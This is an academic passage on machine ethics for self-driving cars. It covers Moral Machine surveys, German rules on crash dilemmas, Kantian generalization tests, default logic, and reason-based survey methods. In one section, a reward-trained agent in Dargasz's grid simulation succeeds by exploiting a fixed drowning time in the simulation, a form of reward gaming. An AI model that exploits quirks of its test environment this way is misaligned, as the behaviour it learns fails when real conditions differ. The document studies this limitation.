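She asks readers to imagine a supermarket car park full of cars that swerve to avoid children at the expense of old people. Children could run about safely, but old people could hardly risk going shopping. If cars instead always had to avoid pedestrians in the road, even by driving onto the pavement, the road would become the safer place to walk. In her view, a rule that disadvantages jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for a minor offence. She adds that traffic in places like Manhattan is so dense that people who never jaywalk may be unable to cross at all.

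The car park example is exaggerated. Cars there move slowly and can usually stop, so a rule for cases where somebody must be hit would rarely apply. But the accumulation is real. If human drivers chose as Moral Machine users did, the old would survive in about a quarter of the crashes where a driver could spare only the old or the young. If designers made every car follow the majority's choice, the old would survive in none, unless some other feature decided the case.

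Jaques thinks it is obvious that no rule can be allowed to depend on age, because old people have the same right to go to the shops as anyone else. A defender of a rule that favors the young could reply that everyone who reaches old age benefited from it when young. Like Jaques's argument, this reply is about the effects of the rule as a whole. Thinking about policies therefore does not settle the question of age, though it does reveal considerations that a picture of one crash leaves out.

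The obvious response to Jaques is to ask people about rules, as Bigman and Gray did. When they offered only a program that saves children and one that saves elderly people, 96.1% of respondents chose to save the children, according to Paulo and colleagues. Asking about programming was therefore not enough to remove the preference for children, which fell only when people could choose equal treatment.

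Even then, respondents had to guess what equal treatment meant. Paulo and colleagues point out that a car could treat people equally by ignoring personal features and staying on course, or by choosing at random. If it chose at random between a larger group and a smaller one, the larger group would die in about half of these crashes. Many respondents chose equality over saving more lives, yet only 0.3% wanted to save fewer. Some of them might have answered differently if they had been told what the car would do.

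A survey about policy also has to measure how much each outcome matters to respondents. The Conversation gives the example of a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the car minimises expected harm, it should protect the child only if the child's death counts for more than five times the pensioner's. A respondent who always spares the child in dilemmas where either choice means a certain death might put that ratio at two or at twenty.

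Chan, Dardashti and colleagues came closer to asking such a question in *What Should AI See?* (2022), which surveyed people about what a car's camera system should "see". The system assigns probabilities to the possible objects in an image and by default selects the most probable one, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. A designer can instead assign each mistake a severity and have the system select the answer with the lowest expected severity.

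In their example, the system gives a 60% probability that part of an image is street and a 40% probability that it is a dog. Mistaking a dog for street costs 2, and mistaking street for a dog costs 1. The expected costs are

$$\text{street: } 0.4 \times 2 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{dog: } 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$$

so the system reports a dog even though street is more probable. If the cost of missing a person is high enough, the car will miss very few people but will often brake for nothing.

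Between June 2019 and November 2020, participants proposed 5,045 ratings of how serious different mistakes were. These ratings apply to every image the car processes, so they are judgments about a policy. They measure how much each mistake matters as well as which is worse. People who answered as passengers gave significantly different ratings from those who answered as other road users, and the difference affected how reliably the system would detect pedestrians at a critical distance. The researchers neither recommend nor advise against using the results.

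This survey answers much of Jaques's objection, but participants still judged individual objects in street scenes. To judge a policy by her standard, they would need to know who is injured more often under each set of costs and how people change their behaviour in response. Researchers could describe those consequences in the question, but somebody would have to work them out first.

Jaques also wants people to be able to refuse the choice. Engineers and planners might add crossings, put up guardrails or improve sightlines so that cars face fewer dilemmas, and she suggests a random rule for those that remain. A questionnaire with a fixed list of options would miss any solutions its designers had not thought of, but open questions or a public meeting could find some of these. So her argument counts much more against the Moral Machine's data than against surveys in general.

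The objection affects whether the public will accept a rule, as well as whether the rule is correct. Someone who approved of sparing a child over an old person in a survey picture may reject the same rule after a year of news reports about cars hitting old people.

### Choices that a majority may not make

The moral philosopher John Harris thinks some rules would be wrong even if everyone had considered their consequences and approved. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step plan to Awad and colleagues. He says they first find out what the public would prefer, and second, use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that self-driving cars have the best solution. Third, they presume that agreement gives moral licence, and fourth, they conclude that they may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris argues that they fail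 at every step.

Awad and colleagues do not defend the step from agreement to moral licence, since they deny that public preferences must decide policy. But Harris's objection would still apply to anyone who did take that step:

1. Innocent road users have rights, including a right to equal standing, that other people's preferences cannot override.
2. A rule that selects victims by personal characteristics violates that standing.
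3. Therefore, public support cannot make such a rule permissible.

Harris supports his case with two English court decisions. In R v Dudley and Stephens (1884), the judges rejected necessity as a defence for shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their unconscious cabin boy to stay alive. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins, which would kill the weaker one, but only after a long examination of the facts and the law. Harris thinks it naive to settle comparable questions for cars in advance with an online quiz, and compares this to settling whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would prefer.

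That comparison is not quite fair to the respondents. The Moral Machine asked what the car should do, so their answers, though possibly careless or wrong, express moral views rather than what they would like to be true.

Paulo and colleagues reply mainly to Harris's use of the law. A democratic legislature can change the law and may consider public preferences when it does. A preference is also not immoral merely because it conflicts with existing law, since one could equally conclude that the law should change. Not all courts treat necessity as the 1884 judges did. The judges in the twins case recognised it as a defence, but limited their ruling to that case. German law would treat the sailors' killing as unlawful but excusable, because people cannot be legally required to sacrifice their own lives.

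They add that the sailors faced an emergency, whereas a government that regulates cars has time to choose a general rule. If a car can save only one of two people, a ban on choosing between them means that both die. Paulo and colleagues think that a state's duty to protect life may therefore require the car to choose. Even if they are right, the car would not have to choose by age, because a random choice would also save one person.

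These replies do not refute the claim about rights, and Paulo and colleagues accept a version of it. They write that constitutional rights limit what a majority may enact, and that policymakers need some way to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. The argument therefore limits what majority support can show about a policy's legitimacy, as well as its correctness.

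But rights do not determine what a car should do in every crash. When every available manoeuvre kills an innocent person, each possible victim has the same claim. Savulescu and colleagues observe that moral theories agree that people have equal standing but interpret this in radically different ways. A utilitarian counts everyone's happiness equally and so generally saves the larger group. An egalitarian who wants equal exposure to risk may toss a coin. Equal standing gives a strong reason not to prefer executives to homeless people, but it does not settle whether the car should save the larger group.

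### What Germany decided

Germany had to turn these arguments into rules. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop, with a former constitutional judge in the chair. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, set out 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. Rule 9 covers choices between people, and it agrees with the Moral Machine results on some points and conflicts with them on others:

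| The commission's position | Preference in the Moral Machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Protect humans before animals (rule 7) | Strong preference for sparing humans | Agree |
| General programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable (rule 9) | Strong preference for sparing more people | Agree in part: rule 9 allows this programming without requiring it |
| Make no distinction by age (rule 9) | Strong preference for sparing the young | Clash |
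| Make no distinction by gender or physical constitution (rule 9) | Weaker preferences for sparing women and fit people | Clash |
| People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it (rule 9) | Weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers | Similar direction, though a pedestrian on the road may count as involved |

Awad and colleagues identified three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics: sparing humans, sparing more people and sparing the young. The commission adopted the first, allowed the second with reservations and prohibited the third.

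The commission's reservations about counting lives come from a 2006 judgment on aviation security. Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The commission agreed that nobody may "offset" one victim against another in an emergency.

The commission nevertheless thought that a general program to minimise casualties could be different, because its designers do not know who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk equally for all road users, adopting it was in the interest even of those a car later sacrifices. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand.

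The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. Someone who always cycles alone will more often be in the smaller group than someone who travels with a family, and so gains less from a rule that saves the larger one. A rule that spares the young fails the condition more clearly, because it would immediately disadvantage people who are already old. Members of the commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many it can save, so they called for further study.

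They also doubted that anyone could program an answer to every dilemma. Under rule 8, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be to blame. Courts judge such cases afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and programmers cannot easily turn those judgments into general instructions.

German law now contains part of this position. The Road Traffic Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes requirements for cars that drive themselves in approved areas. In the version amended in May 2026, section 1e requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

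The act does not list these characteristics, so the ban seems to cover wealth and occupation as well as age and gender. The act does not mention the number of people at risk. The size of a group is not a characteristic of any person in it, and the duty to reduce harm could support saving the larger group. Crossing on red is something a person does, so it may fall outside the ban too. Paulo and colleagues, writing before the latest amendment, describe the German regulation of dilemmas as ambiguous.

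A German minister who has to explain why a car did not favour a child can appeal to equal standing, which meets Awad and colleagues' demand for a justification. The public may also be easier to persuade than the Moral Machine results suggest. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less loaded wording, 61.1% of American respondents wanted cars to treat young and old equally. The sample was not German, and public opinion could change after a child's death, so it remains uncertain whether the German public would accept the act.

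Bonnefon criticises the commission because citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, particularly where the specialists disagreed. This criticism is most persuasive on whether to save the greater number of people. The experts were divided on that question, no option openly ranks people by who they are, and the public strongly favours saving more lives. Savulescu and colleagues likewise think public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree.

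But the commission had distinguished between sacrificing an uninvolved person to save several others and choosing whom to save when everyone is already in danger. A useful survey would have to ask about these cases separately and explain the difference to respondents.

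## What moral reasoning requires, and how machines have been made to do it

People who disagree with the German commission's rules can challenge the reasons it gave for them, but critics of a car that runs on averaged survey answers have no such reasons to challenge. Some researchers have therefore tried to build machines that reach verdicts by reasoning. To judge how far they have succeeded, we need to know what a process must do to count as reasoning rather than registering a preference.

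### A promise and a drowning child

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish two kinds of moral judgment using a stock example in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, see a child drowning. An overall judgment, such as "you ought to save the child," takes everything relevant into account. A contributory judgment, such as "the child is in danger, which is a reason to stop" or "you promised, which is a reason to keep going," bears on the overall judgment without settling it.

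A survey that records only choices collects overall judgments. Someone who reasons about a case also states the considerations behind the choice. Suppose they miss dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. If they count this child's danger as a reason, they must count the same danger as a reason when the child is a stranger's, or point to a difference that matters. They resolve the conflict on some ground, here that a death is a far greater loss than a missed dinner. If they learn that a lifeguard is already pulling the child out, they change their mind and go to dinner. The friend waiting in the restaurant can ask for the explanation and dispute it.

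The outweighed promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology even though you did the right thing.

The voting system based on the Moral Machine meets some of these requirements. It applies the same 23 weights to every crash, so it treats like cases alike, and its choice can change when the number of victims does. But if someone asks why a girl's death counts for more than an old man's, the only answer is that the voters' clicks produced that weight.

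Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Designers can reward good conduct, but then the program's only justification for an act is that it maximised the reward. A standard reward is also a single number for each act in each situation, even though several reasons can bear on one act, and it is not obvious how to add different kinds of thing, such as a broken promise and an injury. A designer could use a separate reward for each kind of reason, but the program would still need a way to compare them.

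A machine can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. In another of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples, someone must choose between buying a plane ticket and donating the money to Doctors Without Borders. A person who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does as much good as one who donates because people are dying, but has not responded sensibly to the situation.

People who accept the same reason can disagree about what makes it a reason. A utilitarian thinks the fact that people are dying is a reason to donate because death is a bad consequence, while a follower of Immanuel Kant might appeal to respect for human dignity. A designer can therefore give a machine many reasons without first deciding which moral theory is true. This approach helps much less when the theories disagree about which of two reasons should take priority.

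### Whether judgment needs principles

Treating like cases alike seems to require a principle about which similarities matter, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. He defends this view, **particularism**, on the grounds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of his examples, you borrow a book, which is normally a reason to return it to the lender, and then learn that the lender stole it from a library. Dancy thinks that having borrowed the book then gives you no reason, not even a weak one, to return it to the lender.

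Someone who believes in principles can reply that this principle was badly stated, and that people should return borrowed things to whoever has a right to them. A particularist will look for another exception, such as a friend who has a right to his car keys but asks for them when drunk. Even if a complete principle exists, it may be too long for anyone to write down.

Dancy allows that people have reasons in each case and can state them, but his view is discouraging for designers, who have to put something general into a machine before the cases arise. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose restricting AI agents by explicit reasons. They assume, more conveniently for designers, that what counts as a reason typically stays the same from one setting to another. On their view, harm is a reason against an act in both therapy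 and transport, and new settings mostly add exceptions. This seems reasonable for driving, since injury is nearly always a reason against a manoeuvre, but a particularist would expect the list of exceptions to keep growing.

### The generalization test

One way to reason from a principle is to ask whether an agent's reasons would still make sense if everybody acted on them. The idea goes back to Kant, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) turns it into a formula. The paper starts from the claim that whether a reason is good does not depend on whose it is. Someone who thinks a set of reasons justifies an act must therefore accept that the same reasons justify it for anyone else they apply to.

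Kim and colleagues therefore assess an **action plan**, which consists of an act together with the agent's reasons for it. In their example, someone sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one:

$$\big(C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a)\big) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

Here *a* is the agent and ∧ means "and". *C*₁(*a*) stands for "*a* wants an item on display in a shop", *C*₂(*a*) for "*a* can get away with stealing it" and *A*(*a*) for "*a* will steal it". The arrow with the subscript *a* means that *a* regards the two conditions as justifying the act. The act does not follow logically from them, since many people who want an item and could get away with stealing it still don't steal it.

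The test itself uses modal logic, the logic of what is possible and necessary. Writing *C*(*a*) for all of the agent's reasons together, an action plan is generalizable if and only if

$$\Diamond_a\, P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

The symbol ∀*x* means "for every agent *x*", so the first part inside the large brackets describes a world in which everyone has adopted the plan. The rest means that *a*'s reasons still apply in that world and that *a* carries out the act. *P* means that all of this is physically possible together, and the diamond with the subscript *a* means that *a* can rationally believe what follows it. The formula therefore requires that the agent can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's reasons still applied and the agent carried out the act.

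A thief who steals because he wants something and can get away with it cannot believe that both reasons would still hold if everyone did the same. Shops would install security measures, and he could no longer get away with it. His plan therefore fails, and the theft is wrong.

Kim and colleagues hold that, to be right, a plan must pass the test and meet two further requirements. The agent must respect other people's autonomy, which roughly means not interfering with their ethical plans without their informed consent. Among the plans that pass the test and respect autonomy, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most total benefit for everyone affected.

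The conditions in the formula are the reasons the thief consciously offers as sufficient, which need not be what psychologically moved the thief. Applying the test therefore doesn't require reading the agent's mind, but the quality of the result depends on the quality of the stated reasons.

### A car in the bus lane

Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to use the bus lane illegally whenever this would save the passenger time. Kim and colleagues treat the designer of a self-driving car's software as the agent. The reasons for the plan are that the passenger would like to arrive sooner and that using the bus lane makes this possible. If every car with an impatient passenger used the lane, it would fill until it was no faster than the rest of the road. The second reason would no longer hold, so the plan fails. The thought experiment is also less hypothetical for software than for a shoplifter,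 because one update can put the plan into every car the company has sold.

Logic alone cannot establish that the lane would fill, because that depends on how many cars are in the jam and how many of their passengers are in a hurry. For Kim and colleagues, the principle determines what must be true for the plan to be ethical, and observation determines whether it is true. For the theft, they suggest asking shop owners how they would react if stealing became widespread. Earlier, in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) had proposed polling people on whether a thief could still get away with it, and described popular opinion as a possible first approximation to rational belief. Respondents in such a poll predict what people would do rather than judge whether theft is wrong. For the bus lane, a traffic simulation would be better than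 a poll.

Another of their driving examples shows how much can depend on such facts. An ambulance driver might use the siren and lights on every trip, emergency or not, because they shorten the journey. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens. Evidence that this would happen counts against the plan.

The second example concerns a driver who pushes into a busy road without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world this is acceptable because other drivers expect it and make room. Where nobody expects it, pushing in may cause a crash, so waiting produces more total benefit. A manufacturer could therefore program its cars to join traffic differently in two cities without accepting that right and wrong differ between them, because the same principle gives different results when drivers behave differently.

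In a third case, a pedestrian runs in front of a fast car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard might cause a collision, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because only braking is compatible with everyone's plans to stay unhurt. They see little point in surveying drivers' opinions here, since physics determines what is possible.

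This case exposes a weakness in their autonomy requirement. Braking passes because the agent can rationally believe that the people behind might escape injury, even if this is improbable. It would still pass if there were five people in the car behind and a 99% chance that they would all die. Comparing total benefit would not change the result, because the agent compares only plans that have already passed, and failing to brake has not. If every available manoeuvre is certain to kill someone, as in the Moral Machine, all the plans appear to fail, leaving the agent with none to choose. Kim and colleagues point out that their own example is not a trolley dilemma, because braking does not necessarily cause an accident.

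### How the reasons are described

A designer who dislikes the result for the bus lane can try describing the reasons more narrowly:

| Reasons for using the bus lane | If every car with these reasons used it | Result of the generalization test |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger would like to arrive sooner, and the bus lane is faster | The lane fills up and is no longer faster | Fails |
| The passenger is late for a job interview, and the bus lane is faster | Few cars qualify, so the lane stays faster | Passes |
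| The passenger is bleeding heavily, and the bus lane is the fastest way to a hospital | Few cars qualify, so the lane stays faster | Passes |

Kim and colleagues try to prevent such tailoring by requiring the most general set of conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. Their thief's plan refers to an item in a shop because the thief's justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. Similarly, a designer who would also open the bus lane to passengers late for a wedding or a flight does not regard the interview itself as relevant. The plan's condition should therefore be that the passenger is late for something important. Many cars in the morning rush meet that condition, so the plan fails again.

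The generalization test rules out insincere descriptions but not odd convictions. A designer who truly believes that only job interviews justify using the bus lane has already given the most general conditions, and so passes. The test therefore cannot distinguish the job candidate from the passenger who is bleeding. The designer has to use the other two requirements for that, for instance by comparing the benefit to each passenger with the delay to everyone on the buses.

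The conditions a machine acts on are easier to discover than those a person acts on, because an inspector can read them in the program. But the inspector cannot tell from the program whether its designer would have accepted broader conditions.

Acts that seem harmless can also fail the test. A navigation program might send a car down a quiet side street to avoid a jam. If every car in the jam took the side street, it would be no quicker, so this plan fails for the same reason as the bus lane plan. Most people would say that a single driver who takes the side street wrongs nobody, although the residents might disagree. Using the bus lane seems wrong because it delays the buses and is unfair to drivers who wait, but the plan fails the test because the trick stops working when everyone tries it.

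Conversely, some rule-breaking passes the test of whether it would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it. If every car ran red lights at empty junctions to save time, each would still save time. The designer would need another reason to object, perhaps the chance that a camera misses a cyclist in the dark.

### Reasons that can lose

The generalization test assesses one plan at a time. In traffic, there are usually reasons for and against the same manoeuvre, and new information may arrive halfway through. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for this kind of reasoning. Dargasz (2025) explains it and builds a learning agent around it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

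A **default** is a rule of the form *X* → *Y*, which supports the conclusion *Y* when *X* holds, unless something stands in the way. It is a formal version of a defeasible reason. A set of facts *W*, a set of defaults *D* and a **priority** order < among the defaults make up a default theory:

$$\Delta = \langle W, D, < \rangle$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the car cannot stop in time. Its cameras also detect a human shape on the pavement, where the car would end up if it swerved. The designer has supplied three defaults:

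- δ₁: if there is a pedestrian ahead, swerve.
- δ₂: if there is a bystander on the pavement, do not swerve.
- δ₃: if there is a human shape on the pavement, there is a bystander on the pavement.

The designer has also specified that δ₁ < δ₂, which gives the reason not to swerve priority over the reason to swerve.

To reach a conclusion, the car looks for a set of defaults that it can consistently accept. Relative to such a set, a default is binding if it meets three conditions:

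1. The facts, together with the conclusions of the accepted defaults, trigger it by making its "if" part true.
2. They do not contradict its conclusion.
3. No other triggered default with higher priority defeats it by supporting the opposite conclusion.

A set is a **proper scenario** if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Here δ₂ and δ₃ form one. The human shape triggers δ₃, which yields the conclusion that there is a bystander, and that conclusion triggers δ₂. The pedestrian triggers δ₁, but δ₂ has priority and defeats it, so the car should not swerve. δ₁ and δ₃ do not form a proper scenario, because δ₃ would still yield the conclusion that there is a bystander, which would trigger δ₂.

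A clearer image shows that the "bystander" is a shop mannequin. The car adds this to its facts, along with the general knowledge that mannequins are not people. The facts now contradict the conclusion of δ₃, so δ₃ is no longer binding. Without a bystander, nothing triggers δ₂, so nothing defeats δ₁. The only proper scenario contains δ₁ alone, so the car should swerve.

The car has withdrawn a conclusion without giving up any fact or rule, which ordinary deductive logic does not allow because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The two reasons were also defeated in different ways. The bystander outweighed the pedestrian, who was still a reason to swerve. The mannequin removed the reason against swerving, much as the library's claim removed the reason to return the book to the thief.

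The logic treats each fact as either true or false, but a camera system might give a 70% probability that the shape is a mannequin, so somebody has to decide how probable a fact must be before the car accepts it. The logic also does not add reasons together. Five pedestrians ahead trigger δ₁ just as one does, so a single bystander still defeats it. To change that, the designer would have to add a default about larger groups and decide where it ranks. If the designer had specified no priority at all, there would be two proper scenarios, one for swerving and one against, and the logic alone would not determine which one to follow.

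### Restricting an agent that learns

Dargasz tested these ideas on a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet someone on the bridge and would push them into the river if it drove on. It may also see someone fall into the river from the shore. People in the river drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out.

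The agent used two default rules. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push anyone off, and a person in the water is a reason to rescue them quickly. Rescue had priority. The agent learned these rules from feedback by a moral judge, which in the experiments was a program Dargasz wrote.

At every step, the software identifies the morally relevant facts and finds a proper scenario, choosing at random if there are several. The result limits what the agent may do. If the agent must not push anyone, a filter called a shield blocks any move that a trained neural network rates as likely to push someone, and the agent chooses the best remaining move for its delivery. If the agent must rescue someone, a separate network trained for rescues controls the agent until nobody is left in the water.

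In 1,000 test runs, the agent delivered the package every time. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued them every time. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times. These were exactly the cases in which it detected a conflict between its two duties, so it followed its priority order without exception.

Dargasz compared it with another agent trained on a single reward that combined the moral goals with the delivery. That agent also made every delivery and every rescue, but never pushed anyone. It had learned to wait one step until the person moved out of the way, which still left enough time to reach the river.

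The rival did better on results alone, but Dargasz replies that it had exploited the fact that the time until someone drowned was fixed in the simulation. Outside the simulation, nobody knows how long a swimmer will last, so an agent that relies on having a step to spare may arrive too late. To test her agent without fixed timing, she started it 1,000 times in the middle of the conflict, with a 10% chance at each step that the swimmer would drown and a 50% chance that a collision would push the other person into the river. It arrived in time in 761 runs and pushed someone 456 times. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30% per step, it arrived in time in only 413 runs and still pushed someone 450 times.

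So the agent kept to its priority when the odds changed, as its design guarantees. It is less clear that it should have, because the case for pushing one person to save another weakens as the rescue becomes less likely to succeed. Dargasz acknowledges that her agent cannot consider such probabilities when it reasons. She could not run the rival under the same conditions, because the method for setting its reward works only when no outcome depends on chance. The experiments therefore don't show which agent handles uncertainty better.

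Correct reasoning also does not guarantee correct action. In another test, with two bridges, someone always stood on the left one during training. Dargasz then moved that person to the right bridge, and the agent pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. Its rule against pushing had not changed, but the network behind the shield had never learned that anyone could be on the right bridge. After she retrained that network and the one for deliveries, the pushing stopped.

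The largest test used a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four moving people. The agent again made all 1,000 deliveries, and it completed 568 rescues in the 577 runs where someone fell in. It pushed people 40 times, always when its duties conflicted. The computation to set the rival's reward had not finished after two hours, which suggests that explicit reasons may scale better than that alternative. But the test, with its small grid and only two reasons, was still far simpler than a city street.

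Jahn and colleagues, including Dargasz, want to apply the same approach to other AI agents, such as language models. They illustrate it with an imaginary therapy assistant that has a reason to protect private data and a stronger reason to follow a patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the assistant gains a new default rule for such cases, which takes priority over privacy. The example is conceptual, and the full system has yet to be evaluated.

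The example does show how an explicit theory is useful to a critic, since the adviser can see which reason led to the assistant's silence and correct it directly. In such a system, the stated reason for an obligation is also the one that produced it, which we can't assume of a language model's explanations.

### Who sets the priorities

If the same patient adds, "please do not intervene", the assistant has a reason to report the danger and a reason to follow the patient's wish, with no priority between them. Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the underlying AI agent, which can estimate the risk and the chances of a successful intervention. Explicit reasoning therefore does not settle this harder case unless somebody supplies another priority.

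The generalization test has a similar gap. It doesn't require anyone to rank reasons, but someone still has to accept it as a moral principle and decide what the other two requirements mean. Kim and colleagues measure benefit by adding it up over everyone affected. They say they use the total partly to keep the exposition simple, and that one could instead follow Rawls and maximise the benefit of the person who gets least. A car that protects the person at greatest risk may drive quite differently from one that minimises total harm.

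Dargasz envisages a person or group, in place of her program, teaching an agent its priorities, but thinks that not just anyone should be allowed to impose their moral convictions. She suggests involving ethicists and starting from reasons that many ethical theories support, because she does not want to rely on vague public intuitions. Kim and colleagues are sceptical of relying on ethicists' intuitions, because experts notoriously disagree and nobody can check their intuitions without already knowing the right principles.

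Dargasz's experiment illustrates the disagreement. She argues that putting the rescue first is sound as long as the judge does not know how long the swimmer will last or whether a collision would push the other person in. The doctrine of double effect might permit this, but Foot's rule, which puts not injuring people before helping them, would forbid it. Under Foot's rule, the agent would have had to wait for the bridge to clear. In the version with a fixed drowning time, it would probably have made the same rescues without the 44 pushes, but in the version where drowning was random, some swimmers would have died while it waited. Horty's logic works equally well with either order of priority.

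## Surveys that ask people for their reasons

Someone must supply the reasons that a machine weighs and set their priorities. Designers who do not want to leave this to a few ethicists can ask the public. The Moral Machine collected only people's choices, but a survey can also ask people why they chose as they did.

### A vote with a reason attached

One such survey platform, N-Reasons, appeared as a prototype in Anderson and Anderson's collection. Its designer, Danielson (2015), reports three experiments with it in *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*. Participants answer each question yes, neutral or no, and must either write a reason for their answer or adopt reasons that earlier participants wrote. If someone adopts several reasons, the software splits their vote among them. The page shows the reasons with their vote counts. Danielson divided the participants into groups of 53 people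 on average, so that a typical participant saw four to six ranked reasons rather than dozens of loose comments.

In the first experiment, a robotic train is about to hit five people and can turn onto a side track, where it would kill one. The participants were 500 experts and members of the public, recruited from 2009 to 2011, and 388 students in later university classes. About 37% of the votes were for turning, 37% were neutral and 26% were against. In an earlier study by the legal scholar John Mikhail, 90% approved of a human bystander diverting the trolley. The neutral option may explain part of the gap, but even without the neutral votes, only 59% were for turning.

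The reasons explain much of the rest. These are some of the most popular ones, each with its support inside the group that saw it:

| Reason | Answer it supported | Votes in its group |
|---|---|---|
| If deaths are inevitable, the robot should minimise them | Yes | 27 of 31 |
| All six were foolish to be on the tracks, so save the larger number | Yes | 27.8 of 66 |
| The robot should stop the train, and whoever runs the railway is at fault | Neutral | 18.4 of 22 |
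| The robot should stop the train, and a competent engineer would make sure it could | No | 30 of 118 |
| The five took a risk, and the man on the empty track did not | No | 20.2 of 44 |
| A robot should not be programmed to trade one person's life for public safety | No | 11 of 22 |

Many of the people who voted no, and many who voted neutral, thought that the train should stop. An analyst who saw only the votes would probably take a "no" as an objection to sacrificing one person for five, which is the last reason in the table. Other respondents blamed the people on the track. Those who blamed all six voted yes, and those who blamed only the five voted no. Both groups may accept the principle that people who take a risk have a weaker claim to protection, but they disagree about who took the risk.

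The people who insisted that the train should stop were denying the facts of the case. Jaques wanted respondents to be able to refuse such a choice. Some of their suggestions, such as sensors that detect people on the track, are useful to an engineer, but they don't help a programmer decide what the train should do when it cannot stop.

The second experiment tested whether people answer this way only when a robot decides. Erik Thulin, a student in Danielson's group, gave 73 online workers the version with a human bystander at the switch. Almost half of them adopted the same reason for a strong yes, that the bystander could throw the switch and also shout a warning to the man on the side track. Wishful thinking is therefore not limited to questions about robots. However, none of the popular reasons blamed the people on the tracks, which led Danielson to suspect that people shift blame onto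 the humans nearby when a machine takes the driver's role. He calls this comparison his most tentative, because the two surveys had different participants and asked about different topics alongside the trolley question.

In the third experiment, he asked 92 students in five classes who was responsible when a driverless car accidentally killed a child. All 21 voters in one class backed the same reason, which blamed the parents, the child or the manufacturer, depending on the circumstances. In another class, 14 of 20 answered that nobody was responsible, since neither a human nor a computer could have prevented the death. The question prompts people to look for someone to blame, so the answers are weak evidence that robots cause blame to shift.

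The differences between the classes also show a weakness in the method. Because participants read earlier answers before giving their own, 21 votes for a reason may come from one student who thought of it and 20 who found it good enough. Danielson accepts this in exchange for a short, readable list. A researcher could avoid some of the problem by having participants write a reason before they see anyone else's, then letting them switch to another. Counting the switches would also measure how many participants changed their answers after reading other people's arguments.

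### Reasoning before answering

Danielson's participants could choose first and look for a reason later, but other researchers make people reason in a particular way before they answer. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, used Rawls's thought experiment of the **veil of ignorance**. Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

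The seven experiments had more than 6,000 participants. In the one about self-driving cars, a car could save either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Participants first imagined that they had a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, and said what they would want the car to do. Someone in this position has a 90% chance of dying if the car protects its passenger and a 10% chance if it saves the pedestrians. Participants then answered an ordinary policy question about such cars, which didn't ask them to imagine those odds. A control group answered only the ordinary question.

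People who had reasoned behind the veil of ignorance were more likely to want cars that save the larger number of people. Huang and colleagues found the same shift in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity. They report that the shift did not come from anchoring on the first answer, thinking about probabilities, or simply taking other people's perspectives.

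A change in people's answers isn't always an improvement, but there is a good argument that this one is. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* finds that whether people take the perspective of a passenger, pedestrian or observer strongly determines what they want the car to do in a crash. Someone who wants cars to protect passengers only because they expect to be one is not making a considered judgment in Rawls's sense, and the veil of ignorance removes that motive.

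Critics reply that the experiment replaces one kind of self-interest with another. According to *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023), Martin, Kusev and colleagues objected that a person with a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. Martin's team ran a version with even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. The chance of dying is then one half whatever the car does, so self-interest favours neither option. Support for saving the larger group still rose. However, the comparison group imagined only being the passenger, so part of the rise could come from removing the passenger's viewpoint rather than from anything the veil adds.

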